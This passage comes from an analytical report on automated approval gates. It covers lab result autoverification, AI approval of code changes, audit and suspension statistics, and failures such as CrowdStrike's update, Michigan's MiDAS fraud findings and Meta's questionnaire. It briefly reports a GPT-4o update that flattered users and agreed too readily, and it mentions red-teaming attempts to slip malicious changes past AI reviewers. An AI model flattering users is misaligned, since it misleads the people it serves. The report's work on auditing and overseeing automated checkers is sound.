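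In the second stage, the software counts the reports it passes that staff then issue unchanged. When the count reaches a target, such as 3,000, the software starts releasing that kind of report itself. If staff correct a report the software passed, because a rule is missing or badly set, the count returns to zero and automatic release stops. This stage showed, for example, that the limits for urea were too wide and that cortisol, which varies over the day, needed a rule about sampling time.

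By the rule of three, 3,000 uncorrected reports in a row suggest that staff would correct fewer than 0.1%. But the count restarts after each correction, which gives the software another chance to pass. If staff would correct one report in 1,000 and never improved the rules, the count would reach 3,000 after about 19,000 reports on average. Staff also see the software's verdict before they issue the report, so they may accept some of its mistakes.

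Jin and colleagues cite a Chinese standard that calls for validation over at least three months, 50,000 reports, or both, followed by a yearly check over at least ten working days, 5,000 reports, or both. If staff carefully review 5,000 released reports and find nothing wrong, the upper limit on the false release rate is 0.06%. A fault that appears the day after the yearly check could go unnoticed for a year, so a laboratory also needs to retest after changes and keep monitoring between yearly checks.

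### What release rates and complaints show

Other laboratories that Çinpolat cites release between 75% and 95% of results automatically, compared with 71% in Çanakkale. Marquardt and colleagues consider 50% acceptable at first and think that more than 95% may be possible. The rate varies widely between tests. In Çanakkale, the software released 98% of LDL cholesterol results but only 48% of glucose results, mainly because the laboratory often didn't know whether the patient had fasted. These figures show how much work a checker saves, but they are weak evidence of safety because a laboratory could raise all of them by widening its limits.

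The most impressive safety record comes from KingMed, where the software has released over 3.5 million reports since 2019 without a clinical complaint, according to Jin and colleagues. They also say it releases about 80,000 reports a day. At that rate, 3.5 million reports would take about six weeks, so either the software released far fewer per day for most of the period or the two figures measure different things.

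The rule of three gives an upper limit of less than one complaint per million reports. But a false release leads to a complaint only if a doctor notices the error, attributes it to the laboratory and reports it. If 1% of false releases led to complaints, 300 false releases would have a 5% chance of producing none. If 0.1% did, 3,000 false releases would have the same chance.

The chance that someone notices an error is probably low for this type of checker, because it releases results that look unremarkable. A doctor who receives a normal potassium result has little reason to question it, even if the patient's true level is dangerously low. If the patient then gets worse, the doctor may well blame the illness.

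### Code changes that merge without a human reviewer

Software companies can count reverts, which are changes they later undo, and this is a somewhat better signal than complaints. Several have published revert figures for changes that language models approved.

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a repository that receives over 400 changes a week. A language model labels each change as high or low risk, and an agent approves the low-risk ones. A person must approve the rest, along with any change to 100 or more files or to protected parts of the code. A low-risk label means only that a mistake in the code should do little harm, not that the code is correct.

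Vercel first ran the classifier without letting it approve anything, and spent about three weeks adjusting its instructions. It then showed developers the labels and let them object before the agent started approving changes. The classifier labelled 92% of security changes and 93% of changes affecting data integrity as high risk, so the other 8% and 7% could merge unread unless another rule stopped them.

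Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two (0.39%) of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. The company puts the upper limit on the revert rate for unreviewed changes at 0.6% and concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference.

However, developers chose which changes to have reviewed. If they asked for a review when they were unsure, the unreviewed changes were safer to begin with. Vercel could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which low-risk changes get a review. It would need about 5,200 changes in each group, or roughly six months of work in this repository, to have a 90% chance of showing that skipping review adds no more than 0.4 percentage points to a revert rate of 0.4%.

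The 58% in the title is also hard to reconcile with the company's statement that 43% of low-risk changes still got a review. If only 57% of low-risk changes skipped review, the share of all changes that skipped it should be lower, unless almost none were high risk. The two figures may come from different periods.

Customer.io, which makes software for sending messages to customers, has a similar record. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports more than 500 AI approvals over three months without a production incident. The AI approves over 60% of all changes and sends the harder ones to people. With no incidents in 500 approvals, the upper limit on the incident rate is 0.6%, or three incidents every three months at this pace.

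This limit applies to incidents, and a bad change doesn't always cause one. Bates describes a change that would have sent users' names and email addresses to an external service that would have stored them. The code passed its tests, but the AI caught the problem. If it hadn't, nothing would have crashed and the incident count might still be zero.

### Intercom's revert rates

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI approves over 19% of changes in the company's two main codebases with no human reviewer. In a pilot of more than 100 AI-approved changes, the company reverted none. Intercom also gives revert rates of 0.53% and 5.39% for backend code, and 0.22% and 2.00% for frontend code.

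The lower rates compare AI-written code with human-written code, so they don't directly measure AI approval. Intercom says agents drive over 93% of its changes. If AI approved about 19% of all changes, people must have approved roughly four fifths of the agents' changes. The low revert rate for AI-written code therefore mostly reflects changes that a person approved.

Comparing revert rates by approver would also be misleading, because Intercom's checker refuses large changes. Suppose that 0.4% of small changes and 4% of large ones need reverting, no matter who approves them. If the checker approves only small changes, its revert rate is 0.4%. If 80% of the changes that people approve are large, their revert rate is 3.3%. People would appear about eight times worse than the checker, although both do the job equally well.

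The comparison by author may have a similar problem, because when agents do most of the work, the changes people still write may be those that are difficult for agents.

### Anthropic's figures and Claude Ship

In November 2026, Anthropic released a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review, fix and approve code changes. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that a change can merge without human involvement if the policy and settings allow it. Anthropic warns that the product may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that Anthropic advises most customers to start in observe-only mode, which is much like a silent trial.

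Anthropic cites figures from the team that develops Claude Code, its programming tool, as evidence for the product. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that the number of merged changes more than doubled from June to September, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before.

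These figures cover all of the team's changes, not just those approved without a human. A classifier decides whether each change needs zero, one or two human approvers. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of Wang's article, gives examples: changes to documentation or wording need no human approver if the automated reviews pass, ordinary product changes need one, and the riskiest code needs two. The team can also switch off many faulty features without reverting the code, so those faults may not show up in the revert rate.

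Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, so errors that models share are a particular concern when Claude also reviews it. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that a second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had already passed. The sample is small, comes from one developer's logs, and may contain mostly changes that seemed to need another look.

### Looking for false releases in operation

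An audit sample is the most direct way to find out how many released items are defective. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that people at Anthropic review a sample of automated approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. The auditors should judge each item without knowing the checker's verdict. They will know it if the sample contains only released items, so it makes sense to include some that the checker stopped. They also need more evidence than the checker had, such as the result of rerunning a stored laboratory specimen on a different analyser.

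Staff can also plant items with known defects and see whether the checker stops them. Clinton says Anthropic's team tries to slip malicious changes past its AI reviewers. A laboratory can do the same with a spiked sample under an invented patient's name, as long as the result can't reach a real record. If the checker stops all 60 of 60 planted defects, it probably misses fewer than 5% of defects of that kind. Planted defects would also reveal a rule that never produces a warning, like the ones at KingMed.

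Past failures are a good source of realistic defects for testing checkers. Clinton reports that Anthropic's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The checks may catch a larger share of bugs in general, because these had already escaped earlier reviews and were probably harder to find than most.

Both methods take time to reveal a change, so a team should also monitor for drift, for example with simple counts. When Mayo's new instruments arrived, the number of results held for haemolysis probably dropped sharply for the three affected tests, and a weekly count might have shown this before a technologist noticed the fault.

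Averages can reveal shifts that are invisible in individual results. Suppose a voltage problem raises every potassium reading by 0.2 mmol/L. A patient at 4.3 now has a reading of 4.5, which breaks no rule. But if outpatients' results normally have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of 100 results has a standard error of only 0.04, so the shift is five standard errors. Çinpolat lists the lack of such monitoring as a shortcoming of the Çanakkale system.

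### An audit plan with numbers

Suppose a software company's checker releases 2,000 changes a month without review, of which 1,600 are routine and 400 affect sensitive code. Each month, auditors examine a random sample of 50 routine changes and another of 100 sensitive ones, which takes 50 hours at 20 minutes per change. After three months, the results are as follows.

| | Routine | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|
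| Changes released | 4,800 | 1,200 |
| Changes audited | 150 | 300 |
| False releases found | 0 | 3 |
| Estimated false releases in the whole group | 0 | 12 |
| 95% upper limit on the false release rate | 2% | 2.6% |

The auditors found three false releases in 450 changes, or 0.67%. This overstates the overall rate because all three were sensitive changes, and the auditors examined a larger share of those than of routine ones. Each audited sensitive change represents four released ones, so the estimate is 12 false releases among 6,000 changes, or 0.2%. The auditors found no false releases among the routine changes, but that group could still contain up to 96. If mistakes in routine changes can do real harm, the company should audit more of them.

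To measure how often auditors miss defects, the company adds 40 changes with known defects to the audit queue. The auditors recognise 32 of them, or 80%. Dividing the estimate of 12 false releases by 0.8 raises it to 15.

The company also plants 60 defective changes among those the checker judges. The checker releases three, so it appears to miss 5% of defects. If it missed real defects at the same rate, 15 false releases would mean that about 300 defective changes had arrived and the checker had stopped 285. The company can compare that 285 with the number of real defects people find among the stopped changes. If they find only 60, the checker released 15 of 75 defective changes, so it misses about 20% of real defects and the planted ones were too easy.

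### When to suspend the checker

A team should decide in advance what would make it suspend the checker. KingMed ends automatic release for a test after a single correction to a report that the software should have stopped. But staff rarely see such errors once release is automatic, so regular audits would make this rule more useful.

Vercel planned to end its experiment if the revert rate for all changes rose from its usual 1.7% to above 5.1%. This threshold was too loose to protect against bad automatic approvals. If 58% of changes skip review and about 0.4% of those are normally reverted, their revert rate would have to reach about 6% before the overall rate crossed the threshold. Vercel also compared the revert rate of unreviewed changes with a separate limit of 1%, which is a much better test.

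Suppose managers at the invented company want fewer than 1% of released sensitive changes to be defective. They decide to suspend the checker for sensitive code if auditors find three or more false releases in a month's sample of 100. If auditors recognise every defect, the chance of a suspension depends on the true rate of false releases.

| True false release rate | Chance of suspension in a given month |
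|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 3% | 58% |
| 5% | 88% |

This rule would usually catch a 5% rate within a month, but could easily take two months or more to catch a 3% rate. Suspending after two false releases would be quicker but would cause more false alarms. One serious false release or a new version of the model should bring back full review, whatever the rate.

After the checker is suspended, people have to review new changes and recheck those it released since the problem began, so the company needs to keep enough reviewers. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 2,000 changes a month takes about 670 hours, or the full-time work of about four people. If the company has moved all its reviewers to other work, managers may be reluctant to suspend the checker even when the audit shows they should.

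## Cases in which an automated gate failed or was disputed

Suspending a checker prevents further false releases, but sometimes the first one has already done most of the harm. On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that its checker should have stopped. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then it had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the record of a hearing two months later, mentions grounded flights, cancelled surgery, disrupted emergency calls and an insurance company's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

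### The 21st field

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike updates the program itself fairly infrequently, but it often sends out files describing suspicious behaviour for the program to look for. According to InformationWeek's *What Did We Learn From CrowdStrike's Congressional Hearing?*, CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 of these updates a day, and the validator that checked them had been in use for over a decade.

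Each update fills in the fields of a template. For each field, CrowdStrike's engineers enter either a pattern to match or a wildcard, which matches anything. In February 2024 the company introduced a new template for attacks that use named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the template defined 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied values for only 20.

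Nobody noticed that the last field was missing, because every test had a wildcard there. A wildcard accepts any value, so the program didn't need to read the field. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases. A stress test in March used an update that matched every possible value, which was a good way to test the program under load but couldn't reveal a missing field. CrowdStrike then released four updates that used the new form, and they all worked.

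On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released two more updates to its Falcon security software, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field instead of a wildcard. The automated validator passed that update because the definition it checked against allowed 21 fields. On customers' computers, Falcon looked for the 21st value in a list of only 20. It read the next piece of memory as the value's address, which was invalid, and Windows crashed.

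CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for releasing the update: the testing in March, trust in the validator, and the success of the earlier updates. None of these was evidence about the 21st field. For the validator, a record of 11 updates a day for ten years would cover about 40,000 updates. Even if all of those had been alike and none had caused a mass crash, the rule of three would still allow one such crash in about 13,000 updates, or about one every three years. But the updates differed, and only four had used the new form. Four successes are consistent with a failure rate of more than 50%.

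CrowdStrike says the validator contained a logic error, but the validator did apply its criterion that an update should fit the written definition. The definition described the program incorrectly. Microsoft's certification tests each version of the Falcon program with the update files that exist at the time, so it couldn't have caught this either.

### What CrowdStrike's corrections repair

CrowdStrike published corrections in August 2024. Some improve the checker, some make its tests or its definition match what happens on customers' computers, and some reduce the harm from the next false release.

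| Correction | What it improves |
|---|---|
| The validator rejects patterns for fields that the program doesn't supply | The checker |
| Every new update is also tested in the part of the program that will read it | The checker |
| The build process compares the number of fields defined with the number supplied | Domain match |
| The program supplies all 21 values | Domain match |
| Automated tests put a real pattern in every field | Domain match |
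| The program checks the length of the list before reading from it | Damage from a false release |
| Updates go to a small group of computers first, then to larger groups | Damage from a false release |
| Customers choose when and where to install updates | Damage from a false release |

The new validator rule prevents only a kind of mismatch that CrowdStrike now knows about. Running each update in the program that will read it is a stronger check, because it can reveal faults that nobody has described. This test resembles the wet testing that Darci Block recommended at the Mayo Clinic. The comparison during the build would have exposed the missing field in February, before any update used the form. CrowdStrike ran this comparison on its other forms and found no further mismatches.

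Checking the length of the list prevents the crash but doesn't make the update correct. A pattern that needs a missing value presumably can't detect the attack it describes, so the customer would have a working computer with a gap in its protection. The update would still be a false release, but a much less harmful one than an update that crashes the computer.

### Releasing in stages

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, first on its own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. The company didn't handle the update files this way because it regarded them as configuration data, not code, although data can also crash a program. Another security firm, Symantec, had already begun releasing updates in stages after a faulty one crashed its customers' computers in 2007, according to a statement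 in the House Committee's record.

A staged release would have limited the harm from CrowdStrike's July update, even with a very poor checker. If the company had first sent the update to 8,500 computers, a thousandth of the number eventually affected, and waited an hour, the crashes would have been obvious and it could have withdrawn the update before anyone else received it.

Staged release works less well if a fault is rare. If an update crashes only one computer in 10,000, a first group of 8,500 has a 43% chance of showing no crashes. If none crashed, the company would release the update to all 8.5 million computers, and about 850 would crash. Staged release works even less well if a fault is hard to see, like a wrong potassium result that falls in the normal range. A laboratory that tried a new rule on a few hundred results first would learn little unless it also audited them.

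CrowdStrike sends out these updates because attackers keep changing their methods, so customers who receive them last stay unprotected for longer. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the company now calls its approach a "system of concentric rings", in which customers choose how early they receive updates. An airline might reasonably choose a later ring than a bank that is under attack.

Withdrawing an item may not undo its effects. Computers that connected after the 78 minutes were safe, but staff at first had to repair the crashed ones manually. About 99% of the Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

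### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), which could decide by itself that someone had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. The items at this gate were accusations, so a false release was a finding of fraud against someone who hadn't committed it.

MiDAS compared what people had told the agency with what their employers reported. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. According to *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed, MiDAS divided the quarter's wages equally among all the weeks, even if the person had truthfully reported no income in some of them.

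Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Her employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. MiDAS would spread this over all 13 weeks at $500 each, so she would seem to have worked during the eight weeks she claimed benefits.

The system then automatically sent her a questionnaire. The federal appeals court explained in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* that MiDAS used logic trees to interpret the answers. Certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to return the questionnaire. If she didn't protest within 30 days, the finding became final. The state could then deny her new benefits, take her tax refund or garnish her wages.

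An unanswered questionnaire is weak evidence of fraud. The recipient may have moved, or may have found a job and stopped checking the agency's website. In this report's terms, missing information should have led to a referral. The 30-day period was supposed to let people correct mistakes, but it could help only those who knew about the finding. By the time Teddy Broe told the agency that he hadn't received its earlier messages, he owed more than $8,000 in penalties and interest.

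According to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It didn't properly review his evidence until September 2015, when it concluded that he had been entitled to the unemployment benefits. It later returned the money.

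Stephen Geskey, who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against using the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The agency's director switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. Both accounts come from *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The US Department of Labor also objected to any automated system making fraud findings.

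### The state's review

The agency later reviewed the unappealed fraud findings from those 22 months. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the case counts and percentages. The last column is calculated from them.

| How the agency had decided | Cases | Reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
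| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Some accounts give a higher figure of 93%, which the Associated Press (2017) reported in January of that year, when the state had reviewed 22,427 cases. If all of these were among the 40,195, the agency must have reversed about 75% of the rest, so the first batch wasn't typical.

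Both percentages are shares of the accusations that MiDAS released, so they don't measure how many honest people it left alone or how much fraud it missed. According to the agency, in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud, so the 85% isn't the share of people who owed nothing. MiDAS may therefore have been fairly good at finding overpayments, but fraud also requires intent, which a comparison of wage records can't establish.

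Some reversals may themselves be mistaken. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases in which staff had taken part, attributes 72% of the reversals to the averaging of wages over a quarter. The Department of Labor had since forbidden this, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers were hard to persuade to do so. A few of the claimants may have worked while claiming benefits. The reversals show that the agency couldn't justify its findings, but they don't show that every finding was false.

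The interim report also explains why involving an investigator didn't help more. If 72% of the errors came from averaged wages, investigators must often have accepted the same misleading figure that the computer used. The drop from 85% to 44% may not be due to the investigators, because the cases MiDAS referred to them probably differed from those it decided alone.

An error rate this high would have shown up in a small test. If auditors had properly investigated ten random findings, they would have had a 99.9% chance of finding at least five that the agency couldn't justify. A silent trial in the first month would also have revealed the errors before anybody lost money.

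### What the courts decided

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a federal lawsuit in early 2017 and committed to the practices it had adopted after switching off automatic decisions.

The two best-known cases had opposite results for the people who sued. In one, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in 2022 that Bauserman and others could recover damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process if they proved their allegations. Two of the three dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third would have kept an older test, under which courts can sometimes award damages, but concluded that it didn't allow them in this case. The state later settled, and the Michigan Department of Attorney General described the plaintiffs as people "falsely accused by their government".

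In the Cahoo case, the four remaining plaintiffs sued two of the agency's managers personally, and a federal appeals court ruled for the managers in 2023. The plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before they lost any money, and the court found that this procedure violated no clearly established law. The court didn't decide whether the questionnaires and notices were adequate.

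These rulings were about notice, hearings and who can be sued. Neither court had to decide how accurate MiDAS should have been, so someone designing a similar system would learn little from them about how much evidence of accuracy is enough.

### A ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated evaluations had looked good and that the small share of users who tried the new version had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

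People made this decision, but they relied on measures that an automated gate could also have used, and a gate that combined those measures would have released the update too. User ratings were a particularly poor safeguard because people often enjoy flattery, so a more flattering version could score better. OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which it thinks may have contributed to the problem. The trial therefore partly measured what the training had encouraged.

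The testers' doubts were vague, and a company can't cancel every release because somebody feels uneasy. But it could refer a release for further review when testers have such doubts. Someone who spent a day reading conversations about users' bad business plans or medical beliefs might have been able to describe the fault that seemed "slightly off", and then write a test for it.

### Meta's questionnaire

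Meta used to have people review changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, children and public debate. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for NPR that internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases get an "instant decision" listing the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team itself would confirm that it had met these requirements before launch.

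Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that the company was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. He added that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly evaluate them on privacy.

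In a discussion with the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, disputed NPR's account. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said people write the rules in advance, for example on when a product must delete data, and software applies them. If the automated review flags an issue or has no rule for it, a person takes over. Meta planned to start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security, and Sherman expected to add accessibility, intellectual property and copyright later.

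The dispute is partly about terminology. People also wrote the rules for potassium in Çanakkale, and the software there still releases results that nobody has looked at. If a Meta product can launch after an instant decision, that decision is unattended whether or not a language model was involved. Sherman's reply does matter for testing, because staff can check written rules one at a time but can't check a model's general judgement that way.

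Under either description, the checker can assess only what teams write in the questionnaire. Suppose 50 of 1,000 projects carry a serious risk and the teams recognise and declare it in 40 of them. A checker that applies its rules perfectly will catch those 40, but it will classify the other ten as low-risk and release them. Sending unfamiliar issues to human reviewers doesn't help if teams don't mention them on the form.

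The team also has a reason to overlook problems. Allyn and Bond report that Meta evaluates product teams partly on how fast they launch. This incentive can affect a team's answers even when nobody lies. For example, a team that thinks its new feature is for adults may tick "no" when asked about children, while a reviewer who asked to see the feature might notice that teenagers would use it most.

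Meta says that it audits the automated decisions. To find the ten projects, auditors would have to examine the products themselves, because if they only reread the questionnaires, they would agree with the checker every time. Meta could also scan each product's code to see what data it collects and compare the result with the form, much as blood banks compare two blood group determinations. The number of products audited this way and the number of undeclared risks found would be better evidence about the system than either side's description of who makes the decisions.

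### Senior sign-off at Amazon

In 2026 Amazon began to require a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change by a junior or mid-level engineer, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Amazon already had ordinary code reviews, so the rule adds a second human check for these changes.

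The rule followed several outages. An internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each failure affected many systems, and linked them to changes made with generative AI. The Decoder says AI "allegedly" caused the outages, which seems appropriately cautious. If engineers use AI for 80% of their changes, about 80% of outages will involve AI-assisted changes even if AI has no effect on the failure rate. To show that it has an effect, Amazon would need to compare the failure rates of changes made with and without AI, preferably changes of similar size and importance.

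The rule may also be hard to follow carefully. If one senior engineer approves the work of ten colleagues who each make four AI-assisted changes a day, and each change takes 20 minutes to read, that is more than 13 hours of reading a day. The engineer would have to skim or let changes wait. A rule based on risk, like Vercel's, would reserve the engineer's time for the changes that could do the most harm. If the main worry is that one mistake affects many systems, staged release addresses it more directly than another reviewer does.

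Still, the rule is a sensible temporary measure. According to the briefing, best practices and safeguards for new uses of generative AI aren't yet fully established. A company also doesn't know which changes are safe to release with less review until it has measured its error rates.

### Causes, and what case reports leave out

In each of these failures, the checker examined something other than what the decision depended on. CrowdStrike's validator examined the definition of a form rather than what the program would do. MiDAS used average wages instead of what a person had earned and intended that week, and OpenAI's trial measured what users liked, not whether the answers were honest. None of this resembles the statistical problem discussed earlier, in which a good checker happens to miss a rare defect. Larger tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped. For example, a thousand more CrowdStrike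 tests with a wildcard in the last field would all have passed.

The failures differ more in how long they lasted. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in 78 minutes and OpenAI withdrew its own in days, but Michigan kept issuing automatic fraud findings for 22 months. The owner of a crashed computer notices the problem and knows which company to call, but a person wrongly accused of fraud might not open the letter, and the agency could easily mistake a rise in fraud findings for success. People at OpenAI and in Michigan had doubts early on but no clear power to stop the release. At CrowdStrike, nobody seems to have suspected anything, so giving staff that power wouldn't have prevented the crash.

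These causes suggest possible safeguards, but case reports can't show how well a safeguard works, because investigators rarely examine gates that never failed. Suppose 40 of 50 failed gates had no staged release. If 800 of 1,000 gates that never failed also had none, the share would be 80% in both groups, and the comparison would give no sign that staged release prevents failures.

Failures that are easy to see are also more likely to be investigated. A mass crash can lead to a hearing in Congress, while a laboratory that releases a few wrong potassium results a month may never find out. The account often comes from the organisation that failed, which knows the most about what happened but also has customers to reassure and lawsuits to defend. CrowdStrike hired two outside firms to review its code. For the other gates, the most useful addition would be reports of near misses, such as an update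 that crashed computers only in the first small group, because records of disasters can't show staged release working.

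## Laws, rules and expert judgement on when a person must decide

The law may entitle someone to a decision by a person, however accurate the checker is. In the European Union, this right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Article 22 does not cover software that accepts vials or merges code changes, because those decisions are not about individuals.

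### When a score is already a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains, although the article reads like a right. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The rules for health data are stricter, so a European version of Doctronic's service would probably need each patient's explicit consent or a special law.

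The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

The German court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". On that basis, the CJEU ruled that calculating the score was itself the decision. Otherwise nobody would have had to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA could have said that it hadn't decided anything, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

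A comment on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, points out that this conclusion depends on a factual finding about what banks do. The court didn't say how often a bank must depart from the scores before its own decision counts, and an agreement rate alone wouldn't show whether loan officers are making their own decisions. Suppose officers at two banks follow 98% of low scores. At one bank they read every file and usually find the score justified, while at the other they just click "refuse". A regulator could tell the two apart by inserting 50 files with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many the officers catch.

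Even when an exception applies, the person affected must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If the exception rests on national law, the CJEU also expects appropriate statistical methods and measures to minimise errors. This comes closest to requiring evidence of performance, but the court set no error rate.

### The British relaxation

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened this part of it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* permits most automated decisions if people can find out about them, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rules have applied in full since 5 February 2026. Decisions that use health data or other sensitive data remain restricted. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, says the change replaces a general prohibition with a more permissive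 framework built on safeguards. While the law was still a bill, the charity Public Law Project objected that it removed an existing right for most decisions and might miss a chance to improve the safeguards.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can decide by regulation whether the human involvement in particular kinds of case counts as meaningful. *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, says human review should be timely, meaningful and competent, and more than a token gesture.

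The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If an official could step in but never does, the decisions would seem not to count as entirely automated.

### Oversight of systems and batches

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI, which includes most credit scoring, to build it so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Under the article, overseers should also know about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output, but for remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

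A separate article requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which developers must declare. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

European medicines law requires a "qualified person", whose training it prescribes, to certify every batch of a medicine before it goes on sale. This person confirms that the factory made and tested the batch as its licence requires, relying on records and colleagues' work rather than inspecting each vial.

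Suppose a classifier usually rejects 500 of every 100,000 vials and today rejects only 40. The qualified person can notice the drop and stop the batch, but cannot find one cracked vial among those it accepted. The draft Annex 22 covers the evidence for the classifier itself.

| Rule | Evidence of performance | A person's involvement | Right to contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Appropriate methods and few errors, with no set rate | Required, unless an exception applies; then on request | Yes |
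| UK rules since 2026 | None specified | On request, with stricter limits for sensitive data | Yes |
| AI Act Article 14 | None in this article, but a separate one covers accuracy | People must be able to oversee and stop the system | None in this article |
| EU batch certification | Manufacturing and test records for each batch | A named person certifies each batch | None |

None of these rules requires anyone to measure how many of the checker's errors the human reviewer catches.

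### The Utah board and the state

American states license doctors, and Utah's dispute over the Doctronic pilot was about whether software could do a doctor's work. On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board argued that every prescription renewal requires clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that judgement, it said, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also complained that it had learned of the pilot agreement only after the system was live.

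At a meeting in March, several members of Utah's medical board said the AI prescription pilot amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). "I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths," said the board's chair, Alan Smith.

The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, mainly because a doctor still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It added that medical professionals had vetted the design, that patients must see a doctor at regular intervals, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory. KUER noted that the reply didn't give the medical professionals' overall conclusions.

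The reply deals well with the risk in April, when doctors still saw every request. It deals less well with the board's main worry, which was what would happen once they no longer did. But the letter described what a renewal should involve, and doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. The board gave no figures on how often doctors catch a problem when they do speak to the patient.

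The state later dropped two drugs from the list, HealthDay reports, and the company behind the acne pilot met the board before the state approved that pilot. Consulting the board earlier might have kept those two drugs out of the first pilot.

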